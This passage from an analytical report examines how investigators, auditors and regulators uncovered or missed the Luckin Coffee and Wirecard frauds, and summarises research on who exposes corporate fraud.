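The observers also worked from the fourth quarter of 2019 into January 2020, while Luckin's figure of 444 covered July to September. Coffee sales change with the seasons, so a count in a slower period would have been unfair to Luckin. Using Quest Mobile data on how many people opened Luckin's app each day, the investigators found about 590 users per shop during their count and 11% fewer in the third quarter. App use is a rough guide to sales, because people can open an app without buying anything, but it suggests that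 the observers visited in a busier period than the one Luckin had reported on.

### Order numbers, receipts and tax

Some investors were already tracking Luckin's orders more cheaply. The app gave each order a three-digit pick-up number, and within a shop the numbers seemed to rise one at a time. An investor could buy one coffee at opening and another at closing, then subtract the first number from the second to estimate the shop's orders for that day.

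The investigators obtained a notice from a WeChat group for shop managers saying that pick-up numbers would skip at random from 23 November 2019. They ran the two-coffee test themselves on 151 of their store-days. The order count implied by the pick-up numbers was always higher than the observer's count, by an average of 106 orders a day. When calculated for each shop, the excess averaged 72%.

Skipped order numbers explain the gaps better than missed customers do. Observers should miss more customers in a busy shop, but the list shows no such pattern. The gap was 34 at a shop in Shijiazhuang with 30 counted orders, and only 47 at one in Shenyang with 677. Luckin might have skipped numbers just to keep competitors guessing, and neither its summary of its own inquiry nor the SEC's announcement mentions the practice, so the claim that it was meant to deceive investors remains an allegation.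 Whatever its motive, Luckin could defeat a check of order numbers by changing its software, but it would have had to send thousands of actors into its shops to fool observers at the counter.

The investigators had counted orders, but they needed receipts to work out how many items customers bought and how much they paid. They collected 25,843 receipts from 10,119 customers of 2,213 shops. Pickup orders averaged 1.08 items and delivery orders averaged 1.75. Deliveries made up only about a tenth of orders, so the overall average was only 1.14. The average would have had to be 1.93 for the 230 orders they counted to match Luckin's figure of 444 items.

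The receipts also showed an average price of 9.97 yuan per item, including free drinks, compared with the 11.2 yuan that Luckin reported. Luckin said about 63% of its items sold for more than half the list price, but only 28.7% of the items on the receipts did. The investigators said they were 99% sure of their average price to within 1%. This was too confident, because the calculation treats each receipt as an independent random draw, and the average customer in the sample had supplied two or three. People who give their receipts to a stranger may also be more interested in bargains than most customers.

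A check on snacks and other goods used Luckin's tax figures. Value added tax in China was 6% on fresh drinks and delivery but 13% on packaged goods such as nuts and juice. Luckin reported that these other products supplied 23% of its revenue, which should have produced an average tax rate of about 7.6%. Its accounts implied 6.5%. Working backwards:

(6.5 − 6) ÷ (13 − 6) ≈ 7% of revenue from other products

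Estimates from the same method had matched Luckin's reported figures until early 2019. The investigators concluded that the company either sold far fewer of these goods than it said or was evading tax. The test is clever because a company that invents taxable sales must either pay tax on them or leave a mismatch that others can find.

Their estimate of Luckin's advertising spending was less reliable. CTR Market Research tracked Luckin's adverts on the screens of Focus Media, a company that places them in lifts and cinemas. CTR valued the adverts at list price, which advertisers rarely pay, so the investigators scaled the total down to 8%, the ratio of Focus Media's actual revenue to CTR's figures for all its adverts. They estimated that Luckin spent 46 million yuan with Focus Media in the third quarter, while it reported total advertising costs of 382 million. They then assumed that Luckin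 had spent as much elsewhere as in the previous quarter, and concluded that it had overstated its advertising by 158%. However, Luckin's discount may have differed from the average, and its spending outside Focus Media could have changed within three months.

### Publication, denial and a rival short seller

The short seller who brought the research to Carson Block had reason to stay anonymous. Binder recounts that in 2013 a Chinese court sentenced Huang Kun, a Canadian, to two years in prison for illegally gathering information on a mining company, apparently for another short seller. Before publishing, Block's team at Muddy Waters asked to see the data the investigators had stored online and spent several days checking their methods. These checks were more reassuring than Block's word alone, but Muddy Waters also stood to profit.

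Chinese media soon named the hedge fund Snow Lake Capital as the report's backer. The fund denied backing it, according to Pandaily's *Luckin’s Luck Ran Out*. In November 2022 Snow Lake published a long report praising Luckin, whose shares then made up about 15% of the fund's assets. Pandaily's *Snow Lake Capital, After Helping Expose Luckin Coffee’s Fraud, Now Praises Its Rebirth* said the fund had never clarified whether it was behind the 2020 report, so its role remains unconfirmed.

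On 3 February 2020 Luckin "categorically" denied the allegations. Vagle and colleagues note that it offered no figures of its own to refute them. It could have done so fairly easily. The investigators had pointed out that each shop had eight cameras of its own, and suggested that investors or auditors ask for footage from randomly chosen shops and compare it with the recorded orders. Luckin might have had privacy reasons not to publish the footage, but it could have shown it to an independent accountant. With its shares falling, it would have had good reason to do so if the 444 sales per shop were real.

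Another short seller, Andrew Left's Citron Research, announced on the day of publication that it had received the same report but was backing Luckin, according to Momentum Works. Citron cited data from Business Connect China (BCC), a Shanghai research company. J Capital Research's *Luckin Coffee (LK)* found that BCC's own report began with scepticism about some of Luckin's figures, and judged that 444 was probably higher than actual sales.

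BCC had also tracked only ten shops. Half were "relax stores", larger shops that took 23% more orders than the others but made up only 4% of the chain, which would have raised the sample's average by about 10%. J Capital had bet against Luckin, but any reader could check its criticisms against BCC's report. Left later told Binder that he had called people with hundreds of millions of dollars in Luckin, who had read the allegations and still believed the business was doing well. Large shareholders may know a company well, but their stake can also make them reluctant to accept bad news about it. Left admitted that the investors he called had been wrong.

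Several analysts and prominent investors also dismissed the report, and the shares recovered in mid-February. GMT Research's *Luckin Coffee Inc. (LKNCY US)* records that J Capital and another short seller, Ash Illuminations, published criticisms that month. On 2 April, two weeks after the board opened its inquiry, Luckin disclosed that its chief operating officer and other staff had apparently fabricated about 2.2 billion yuan of sales, and the shares fell 76%.

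### How close the investigators came

In June 2021, Luckin Coffee (2021) published corrected figures for 2019. They give the number of items sold in an average month, from which anyone can work out sales per shop by dividing by 30 days and by the average number of shops in the quarter. For early 2019, before the fabrication began, this calculation gives the same 244 items a day that Luckin had originally reported, so it seems to be the company's own method. For the third quarter it gives:

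26.24 million ÷ 30 ÷ 3,322 ≈ 263 items a day

The corrected figure for the fourth quarter, when the observers did most of their work, is 271. This is slightly too high because Luckin's method divides by 90 days and the quarter had 92. Dividing by 92 gives 265, so the investigators' estimate was less than 1% too low. They were partly lucky, since even an unbiased sample of this size could have missed by around 5%. They had also counted too many old shops, which should have raised the estimate, so some other error presumably lowered it. For example, observers may have counted two orders collected by one customer as a single order.

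| | Luckin's original claim (third quarter) | Investigators' estimate | Luckin's corrected figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per shop per day | 444 | 263 | 263 (third quarter), 271 (fourth) |
| Price per item, in yuan | 11.2 | 9.97 | 9.8 (fourth quarter) |
| Items other than fresh drinks | 22% | 6% | 13% (third quarter), 10% (fourth) |
| Advertising costs, in yuan | 382 million | about 148 million | at least 213 million |
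| Profit margin at shop level | 12.5% | −25% to −28% | −25% (fourth quarter) |

The investigators' estimates of sales and prices, which they had measured directly and on a large scale, were very accurate. Their estimate of the loss at shop level was also close, although Luckin had by then changed how it calculated that margin, and the match may be partly chance. Their estimate for other products was too low, even though the receipts and the tax figures had matched. Their advertising estimate, which relied on the most assumptions, was also far off. Luckin cut its reported third-quarter marketing costs by 169 million yuan. Even if all of that was fake advertising, the company had overstated its advertising by about 79%, half as much as the investigators alleged.

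The investigators also dated the start of the fraud too late. Luckin began inventing sales in April 2019, but they believed it had started in the third quarter, after the company listed in New York. They therefore treated its second-quarter figure of 345 items a day as genuine, although the corrected accounts imply about 262. The observers had not visited the shops in that quarter, so the investigators had no count to check the figure against.

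The corrected accounts also confirm that the SEC's 45% was a share of reported revenue. Luckin cut its third-quarter revenue from 1,541.6 million yuan to 843.2 million. If 45 yuan in every 100 are false, only 55 are real, so the exaggeration as a percentage of real revenue was:

45 ÷ 55 ≈ 82%

The unrounded amounts show that Luckin had inflated its true revenue by 83%. This fits the count, because Luckin reported 69% more items than it sold and a price about 8% higher than customers paid, and 1.69 × 1.08 is about 1.83. The "45%" in December's newspapers therefore described a slightly larger overstatement than the "69%" in January's, though readers who saw both might have thought that the investigators had exaggerated.

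Luckin's invented revenue grew from 0.25 billion yuan in the second quarter to 0.70 billion in the third and 1.17 billion in the fourth, for a total of 2.12 billion. Real revenue in the fourth quarter was 1.05 billion, less than the invented amount. The two together came to 2.22 billion, just above the company's forecast of 2.1 to 2.2 billion for product sales. The SEC alleged that Luckin fabricated sales partly to meet earnings estimates, and these totals fit that allegation.

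### How Luckin made the false sales

Luckin sold coffee vouchers in bulk to buyers secretly connected to it. QSR Magazine, citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that the vouchers covered tens of millions of cups and that some buyers had ties to Luckin's chairman, Charles Lu. According to the SEC, related parties created the false sales through three purchasing schemes. China's market regulator later counted 123 million false orders, according to Yicai Global's *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says*. The regulator found that Luckin had placed sham orders in the names of individuals and companies, with help from outside firms.

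The buyers needed money to pay for the vouchers. Vagle and colleagues describe how Luckin compensated them through supposed purchases of raw materials and marketing services, a form of round-tripping. The investigators had already noticed that Luckin seemed to have overstated its advertising spending by roughly as much as its shop-level profit, and suggested that it might have recycled the excess into sales. But the main channel was materials, not advertising. In its corrected third-quarter accounts, Luckin removed 278 million yuan of false material costs, more than it removed from marketing.

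The false costs also helped make the books look natural, because a chain that sells more coffee should need more beans and milk. Luckin inflated its costs by 1.34 billion yuan in 2019. That left false profits of about 0.78 billion yuan, enough to make loss-making shops appear profitable.

At least some of the money was real. Luckin's corrected accounts show that the fabricated transactions brought in a net 1.32 billion yuan in cash in 2019, so the false customers had paid in much more than they had received back by the end of the year. A bank could truthfully have confirmed that such money was in Luckin's account without revealing where it came from. In this respect Luckin was harder to catch than Wirecard. The SEC also alleged that employees had altered accounting and bank records and built a fake database of the company's operations. Someone comparing Luckin's internal records might therefore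 have found that they agreed, but neither the money nor the false records increased the number of customers in the shops.

Observers in the coffee shops could show that sales were missing, but they had no way of finding out who had invented them. For the board's inquiry, lawyers and accountants reviewed more than 550,000 documents and interviewed over 60 people. They concluded that Jenny Qian, the chief executive, and Jian Liu, the chief operating officer, had taken part in inventing the sales, along with staff who reported to them. Luckin Coffee dismissed both, then 12 other employees, and disciplined 15 more. The board also asked Lu to resign, citing documents and his degree of cooperation with the inquiry, but its summary did not name him as a participant.

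The investigators also came too late for many investors. Luckin raised more than $864 million from lenders and shareholders during the fraud, much of it in January 2020, when the count was almost finished. In 2022, shareholders who had sued the company settled for $175 million in cash, according to Law360.

### Luckin's recovery

Half of the anonymous report was about Luckin's future, which the investigators predicted badly. They argued that its customers cared only about discounts and that the business had "no chance to see profit". Nasdaq trading in the shares ended in July 2020, and the company sought protection from its American creditors in February 2021. But it kept most of its shops and reorganised under new managers, with the investment firm Centurium Capital in control. Snow Lake, by then a shareholder, credited the recovery partly to new coffee drinks that appealed to more people,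 and partly to the pandemic, which hurt Starbucks's sit-down cafés more than Luckin's takeaway business.

Luckin's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 17.9 billion yuan, about 21 times its real revenue in the same quarter of 2019, according to 中华网's *瑞幸2026Q3净增门店2,599家，全球门店总数达38,909家* (2026). The shops it runs itself had a profit margin of 23.3%, compared with a loss of about 25% seven years earlier. As of November 2025, the company had still not set a date for returning to a major American exchange, according to Caixin Global (2025). Lu and Qian founded another discount coffee chain, Cotti, which opened its 10,000th outlet in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

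## Why auditors and regulators failed, according to the official inquiries

Unlike a reporter, EY could have asked a bank in Singapore how much money it held for Wirecard. Instead, it gave the company clean audit opinions for a decade, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. German regulators could also have examined the partner business long before the collapse. Investigators for the German parliament and the European Union later read EY's working papers and questioned the regulators, so they could compare what EY and the regulators might have learned with what they did.

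### Letters from a trustee

In March 2021 a German parliamentary committee of inquiry appointed four accountants from Rödl & Partner, led by Martin Wambach, to examine EY's files. They worked on sealed laptops in EY's Berlin office, without phones or screenshots. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) and its two supplements follow a common auditing rule that an undocumented check counts as not done. The accountants examined only parts of the audits and did not judge whether any year's audit as a whole was sound.

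From 2015, the main evidence that the trustee money existed was a letter from the trustee, Citadelle, a Singapore company. Wirecard's contract with Citadelle gave it no right to see bank statements or bank confirmations, a strange term to accept when a third party holds the money. Citadelle addressed its letters for 2015 and 2016 to Wirecard's subsidiaries, and the accountants found nothing in EY's files to show that the letters had gone straight to EY. Wirecard could therefore have altered the letters or written them itself.

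Two PDF letters in EY's files, dated 2 December 2016 and for €97.5 million and €84.0 million, showed signs of tampering. When the accountants hovered over the signature or the company stamp, the name "Oliver" appeared. In one letter, they could drag the signature and stamp around the page. The stamps carried electronic dates from February 2017, more than two months after the date on the letters. Oliver Bellenhaus ran Wirecard's Dubai business at the time, but a first name in a file does not prove who made it.

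German audit standards allow auditors to treat a client's documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise, but some of the oddities in these documents were visible even on a printout. In 2016 the trustee's letterhead sometimes gave a company email address and sometimes a Yahoo one, and one account had no letter confirming its year-end balance. EY's own background checks also listed the trustee's representative as company secretary of Senjo, Wirecard's partner in Singapore. This was a possible conflict of interest, because the trustee was supposed to hold money that Senjo had paid in. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had followed up on any of this.

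### What EY asked in December 2018

EY saw the risk. On 6 December 2018 it emailed Wirecard to ask whether any money had come back from the trustee accounts that year and, if not, why not. It also asked how Wirecard knew the trustee had put the money in a sound bank, and what evidence there was apart from the trustee's letters. In notes for a meeting later that month, EY's staff wrote that Wirecard should want to be able to prove the partner business was not a sham.

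They had good reason to ask, because by the end of 2018 the three main partners and the trustee accounts supposedly held almost €1.5 billion for Wirecard. Only one partner, PayEasy in the Philippines, had paid anything into Wirecard's own bank accounts that year. It had paid about €15 million and still owed about €278 million.

On 26 March 2019 the trustee came to Wirecard's head office near Munich and showed EY some bank statements. EY recorded that the balances matched but received no copies. On 11 April it received a letter by email confirming the balances. The letter was dated 12 April and did not give the account numbers or name the bank. The accountants again could not establish that the trustee had sent it directly to EY. About €976 million was supposed to be at OCBC, a large Singapore bank, and a confirmation from OCBC would have answered EY's questions. EY approved the 2018 accounts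 in April without one.

EY even accepted the trustee's letter in place of other tests. It had begun using software that looked for patterns in a client's bookkeeping, and its own instructions required staff to first trace at least ten cash payments, for example on bank statements. Staff could not do this for the partner business because Wirecard's books did not link payments to particular invoices. EY still recorded the cash test as complete and without objections, citing the trustee's confirmation, so the software's results, which were meant to provide fresh evidence, also depended on that letter.

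EY also asked the partners to confirm what they owed, and Rödl & Partner found nothing wrong with how EY sent the requests and received the replies. The weakness was that EY was asking the partners themselves. Their invoices, screenshots of payments and answers during visits were also their own statements, so ten such documents were little better evidence than one. An auditor could have written to the merchants whose payments the partners supposedly handled. EY did not do this for the 2018 accounts, though the *Financial Times* tried it a few months later without any legal powers.

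### Warnings about the partners

The files contained plenty of reasons to investigate further. During the audit for 2014, EY asked its fraud specialists to look into PayEasy. Wirecard had supplied a wrong address, the website did not load, and nobody answered the phone. Two members of Wirecard's management board then obtained emails containing PayEasy's explanations, the last of which arrived less than two weeks before EY signed its opinion on 7 April 2015. EY noted that it had no objections.

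The figures for later years were stranger. PayEasy's accounts for 2018 showed revenue of €666 million and staff costs of €267,000, or about €2,500 of revenue per euro spent on staff. Al Alam, the Dubai partner, reported exactly the same payment volumes for the first two quarters of 2017 as for the same quarters of 2016. In 2018 Wirecard bought payment software from Al Alam and Senjo for €6.5 million each, under contracts with identical technical descriptions. The Al Alam contract named Senjo by mistake six times on one page.

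The business also made little economic sense. Wirecard said its margins were high because the partners served risky merchants, but EY's papers recorded no losses on the partners' debts from 2011 to 2018. Yet Wirecard kept leaving more of its money in the trustee accounts to protect the partners against such losses. As reported sales grew, so did the sum that Wirecard could not use, and it had to borrow or raise money from shareholders to make up the shortfall. The accountants considered this very unusual. It should have worried an auditor more than any misprint, because it explained why a highly profitable business never produced cash.

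In 2016 a whistleblower alleged that staff had manipulated the accounts and tried to bribe an auditor in India, and a separate EY team investigated under the name Project Ring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard audits faulted by German parliament investigator*, EY signed off the 2016 accounts although its audit had raised about 20 issues.

EY's defence that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud is only partly convincing. The people who forged the evidence seem to have included senior managers, whom auditors normally ask for explanations, and Rödl & Partner accepted that fraud is harder to find in such cases. EY's files also indicate that its staff had studied the partner business closely. This supports the defence but also weakens it, because EY knew where the risk lay and had written down the questions that would have exposed the fraud. The quality of the forgeries cannot explain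 why EY settled for answers from the trustee.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, reported EY to prosecutors. In April 2023 it found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. APAS fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors.

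### KPMG's special audit

For the special audit that followed the October 2019 articles, KPMG asked for records of individual payments from 2016 to 2018, the contracts between partners and merchants, and bank statements and confirmations for the trustee accounts. After nearly six months, it had received none of these.

KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), dated 27 April, therefore concluded that the firm could not say whether the partner revenue existed. KPMG had seen bank statements for about €85 million that partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion supposedly paid into the trustee accounts, it had only the trustee's word. KPMG could therefore trace less than 10% of the money that the partners had supposedly paid.

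Citadelle had ended its contract in the last quarter of 2019 and no longer answered Wirecard's enquiries. It had recommended a law office in the Philippines as its successor. Wirecard handed over the accounts in November, but the board's written decision to do so was dated 20 February 2020. KPMG asked for evidence that anyone had checked whether the new trustee was reliable, and received none.

Wirecard also delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. It told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY supplied such minutes four days before KPMG finished its report. Poor filing might explain the missing minutes, but the management board also never signed the final statement KPMG had requested to confirm that it had handed over everything relevant.

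Wirecard did provide more than 200 million payment records for December 2019, from its own new computer system. KPMG's unfinished first analysis found that they broadly matched the partners' invoices, and found no serious reason to doubt their authenticity. But the Munich court has found no sign of a real partner business, so even a large set of matching records does not prove that the business behind them is real. A company that controls a database can make it agree with the invoices, just as Luckin's employees built false records to match false sales.

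KPMG was more careful with the two Philippine bank confirmations that EY had received in March 2020. It wanted the responsible departments of both banks to reply to it directly. When the pandemic delayed those replies, KPMG declined to treat the confirmations as reliable, and in June the banks disowned them. Alexander Geschonneck, the KPMG partner in charge, later told German members of parliament that his team's work was "not rocket science", according to the NZ Herald. He said there had been no bank documents for 2016 to 2018. EY had looked at some bank statements during the trustee's visit but kept no copies, so nobody could check them later.

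An investor could read "could not verify" as a draw between Wirecard and its critics. It was much worse than that for Wirecard. An honest company with €1 billion in the bank can usually obtain a bank statement within six months, especially when its reputation depends on it. Suppose that an honest company would fail one time in ten, perhaps because a trustee was being difficult, and a fraudulent one nine times in ten. Some investors would have put the risk of fraud at 34% after the October articles, on the rough calculation given earlier. They should now have concluded:

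(0.34 × 0.9) ÷ (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1) ≈ 82%

The one in ten and nine in ten are guesses, but the answer stays above 60% even if an honest company would fail three times in ten. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts, but its shares lost about a quarter of their value on the day it published the report. By the earlier calculation, that fall would have raised the same investor's estimate from 34% to only about 50%.

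### BaFin acts against the critics

On 18 February 2019, less than three weeks after the first of the Singapore articles, BaFin banned investors from opening new short positions in Wirecard or adding to old ones for two months. It argued that the falling share price threatened confidence in the market. BaFin had never before imposed such a ban for a single company. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from it, and BaFin took the claim seriously. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* reporters and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020.

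Regulators can reasonably investigate trades made just before a damaging article, because someone may have known it was coming, and trading on that knowledge can be illegal even if the article is true. A short-selling ban does not help find such a person. It restricts honest and dishonest critics alike, and it removes the financial reward for anyone who researches the company next. BaFin's ban also seemed to put the regulator on Wirecard's side, although it had no basis for a view on the accounts because the examination of them had hardly started.

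Under German law at the time, a private body called the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined companies' accounts first, and companies cooperated voluntarily. BaFin could request an examination, but it could take over only if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the panel's work. In February 2019 BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. The panel had still not finished when the €1.9 billion was reported missing in June 2020.

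### Two regulators, each relying on the other

Days after the collapse, the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators, to find out what had gone wrong. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), published that November, assessed the panel and BaFin against European guidelines that both were supposed to follow.

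| What ESMA assessed | Private panel (FREP) | BaFin |
|---|---|---|
| Enough qualified staff | Fully met | Fully met |
| Independence | Fully met | Partially met |
| Choice of companies to examine, 2015–2018 | Partially met | Largely met |
| Choice of companies to examine, 2019–2020 | Fully met | Fully met |
| Quality of examinations, 2015–2018 | Partially met | Not applicable |
| Quality of examinations, 2019–2020 | Largely met | Largely met |

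The grades are milder than one might expect after a fraud of this size, partly because ESMA tried to judge each decision by what people knew at the time. Its reviewers blamed poor judgement and a division of labour that left nobody responsible for dealing with suspected fraud, rather than a lack of staff.

The panel had examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts, but ESMA thought it had paid too little attention to what customers owed Wirecard. When whistleblowers and the press made allegations during the examination, the panel did not follow them up thoroughly or sceptically enough. It then did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017, despite further allegations in the international press, and BaFin did not ask it to. The panel and BaFin waited until October to include the partner business in the 2019 examination, although newspapers had questioned that business months earlier.

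The rules made this worse, because BaFin needed substantial doubts about the panel's work before it could take over, and the panel gave it too little information to form any. Both bodies had to tell prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they thought this required strong evidence, and ESMA doubted that they had the powers to collect it. The two bodies also disagreed about what each should do when accounts might be fraudulent. The BaFin staff responsible for accounts did not know about some relevant press articles, even ones that had sent the share price down sharply.

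BaFin's independence was also in doubt. It reported to the finance ministry often and in detail about Wirecard, sometimes before it acted, which gave the ministry a chance to object. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had used that chance. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team, which was supposed to gather information about risks in the market, had also traded in securities linked to Wirecard. BaFin kept no proper record of its staff's shareholdings.

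BETTER FINANCE (2020), a European investors' group, complained that ESMA had not looked into how BaFin handled the press warnings. That is only partly fair, as missed press reports were one of ESMA's main criticisms. But ESMA left out the short-selling ban and the complaint against the reporters, saying its review covered only the supervision of accounts. ESMA was also badly placed to judge the ban, having formally approved it in February 2019.

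BaFin argued in its defence that the law required the panel to examine accounts first, and that BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's bank, not the whole group. ESMA's findings support much of this. Felix Hufeld, BaFin's president, nevertheless called the affair a disaster in June 2020 and admitted that BaFin had not been effective enough. The division of duties explains why BaFin was slow to check Wirecard's accounts, but no rule required it to act so quickly against the people who doubted them.

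### Parliament's verdict and Germany's reforms

The parliamentary committee reported in June 2021. Its members sharply criticised EY for approving the accounts year after year. "EY could and should have noticed the accounting fraud," said Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). They disagreed more about the government. Critics of Olaf Scholz, then the finance minister, said his ministry should have stepped in over BaFin's short-selling ban because the ban had made Wirecard's claims of market manipulation more believable, The Independent reported. Kiziltepe defended Scholz, a fellow Social Democrat. Angela Merkel, who had raised Wirecard's interests on a visit to China in 2019, told the committee that the company had received no special treatment.

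The parties' disagreement over Scholz is unsurprising, since a general election was three months away. The criticism of EY deserves more weight because it was based on the auditor's own files.

By then parliament had already changed the law. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has been responsible for examining listed companies' accounts, and it can search premises and seize documents when it suspects serious breaches. The reform also barred BaFin's staff from trading shares in the companies it supervises, and it requires listed companies to change their auditor at least every ten years. Hufeld lost his job at BaFin, and the head of APAS was dismissed after admitting he had bought and sold Wirecard shares while APAS was looking into EY's work.

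These changes directly address the deadlock that ESMA described. With today's powers, BaFin could have demanded the trustee's bank statements itself in 2019. It might not have done so, because at the time it believed that the critics were the problem, and a law cannot easily make officials more suspicious of a successful company.

The reform also raised the limit on the damages auditors of a listed company can owe for simple negligence, from €4 million to €16 million per audit, and removed the limit for gross negligence. These changes don't apply to the audits of Wirecard, so anyone seeking large sums from EY has to show something worse than negligence.

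Wirecard has little left to pay the people who lost money on it, so many have tried to recover their losses from its auditor, EY. Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued EY for about €1.5 billion. Thousands of shareholders also claimed damages from the firm, but in February 2025 a Bavarian court ruled that their complaints about EY's audit opinions could not be part of a joint test case against Wirecard's former managers and EY. The court did not decide whether the audits had been negligent.

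The administrator had more success challenging the accounts. A Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated the company's assets. BTW Media notes that the court did not have to decide whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

### Luckin's auditor and the closed files in China

EY's Chinese firm, Ernst & Young Hua Ming, audited Luckin, and its record looks better. On 3 April 2020, the day after Luckin disclosed the false sales, the firm said that while auditing the 2019 accounts it had found that some managers had used false transactions to inflate revenue and costs from the second quarter to the fourth. It told the board's audit committee, and the board set up its inquiry in response.

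Luckin's auditor had an easier task than its German colleagues in one respect. Luckin's quarterly results were unaudited and the fabrication began in April 2019, so the 2019 annual accounts were the first in which the auditor had to test any false sales. It found them during that audit and had no earlier mistake to admit. However, the anonymous report came out when the audit would normally have been under way. The auditor's public statement gives no date for its first suspicions, so it is impossible to say how much the report's customer counts helped it.

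American regulators could do much less. Since 2002 US law has required the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the evidence in them supports the audit opinion. China did not let the PCAOB inspect firms there, and since March 2020 its securities law has forbidden anyone to give such papers to foreign regulators without official permission. The SEC therefore relied heavily on information from Luckin's own inquiry.

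The Luckin scandal helped to change this. In December 2020 the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. More than a hundred Chinese companies risked losing their American listings. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities, and that December it announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its inspectors had examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven.

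Such inspections would probably not have exposed Luckin any sooner. The PCAOB reviews a sample of completed audits, and no firm had completed an audit covering Luckin's false sales when the scandal broke. Inspections may make auditors more careful, but they are a slow way to catch a fraud less than a year old.

### Access and suspicion

Wirecard's auditors had a right to see evidence that was closed to the short sellers and journalists who suspected fraud, but they did not insist on seeing it. The regulators could use their legal powers only in stages, and they directed their suspicions mostly at short sellers.

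Luckin fits this pattern less well. Its auditor did use its access, though perhaps only after outsiders had told it where to look, and the American regulators had no access.

Both frauds came fully to light only after someone with access to the records acted. Wirecard survived the newspaper's evidence and collapsed only after the two banks replied to EY. Luckin's shares recovered after the customer count was published, but they did not recover after the company itself admitted the fraud.

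## What statistical studies say about who uncovers fraud

Famous cases like Wirecard and Luckin, where journalists and short sellers get much of the credit, are a poor guide to how fraud usually comes to light. A newspaper that exposes a fraud has every reason to publicise it, while an auditor who stops one early may get no attention. Researchers have therefore collected hundreds of cases and tried to identify who uncovered each one.

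### Who raised the alarm in 216 cases

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), is the best-known count of who uncovers fraud. The *Journal of Finance* published it in 2010. The three researchers began with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After a few other exclusions, 216 cases remained, including Enron and WorldCom. None of the suits reached a verdict, so these are alleged frauds.

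The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure, which was not always the person who became famous for it. They credited Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called its whistleblower. Shares fell 20% on average in the two days around the date the researchers chose, so that was probably when investors learned something important.

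In 64 cases the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table below shows who revealed it in the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, with a cap so that a few very large cases such as Enron do not dominate the results.

| Who raised the alarm | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
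| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts at banks and research firms | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

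The auditors and the SEC together found only 26 of the 152 cases. Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines, found almost as many, sometimes while looking into something else. With only 152 cases, chance alone could move the share of any of the larger groups by about six percentage points, so the order of those groups means little.

The cases credited to short sellers were mostly inferred. News coverage identified short sellers as the source in only five cases, or 3.5% of the total at that stage. Dyck and his co-authors suspected that other short sellers had stayed hidden, so they looked at short interest, the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back. If short interest was unusually high in the three months before a fraud came to light, they credited short sellers with exposing it. That added 17 cases, ten of which had previously looked like companies exposing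 their own fraud.

The share of frauds uncovered by journalists rose from 13% to almost 24% in the big cases. The researchers think this is because a scoop about a large company does more for a reporter's career. Wirecard and Luckin fit the pattern in that respect, since both were big enough for a scoop to establish a reporter's reputation.

Neither Wirecard nor Luckin would have qualified for the study, because both were foreign companies. Under the study's rules, a journalist got credit only if the article did not attribute its information to someone else. The *Financial Times*'s first Singapore story relied on a whistleblower's documents, so Wirecard would probably have counted as an employee case if it had qualified, even though reporters then spent months looking for the partners' customers. Some of the 26 employee cases may also have involved a lot of journalism, and employees may have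 secretly tipped off some of the reporters in the table.

### Access and motive

Employees may see signs of fraud in their daily work, while short sellers have to search for them in public records. Dyck and colleagues estimated that potential detectors without inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to raise the alarm. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they weighted the cases by penalties. Outsiders seem to find it worthwhile to investigate a fraud if it is big enough.

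Money also affects whether employees speak. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed the fraud in 41% of the healthcare cases but only 14% of the others. Healthcare may differ in other ways, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for industry characteristics.

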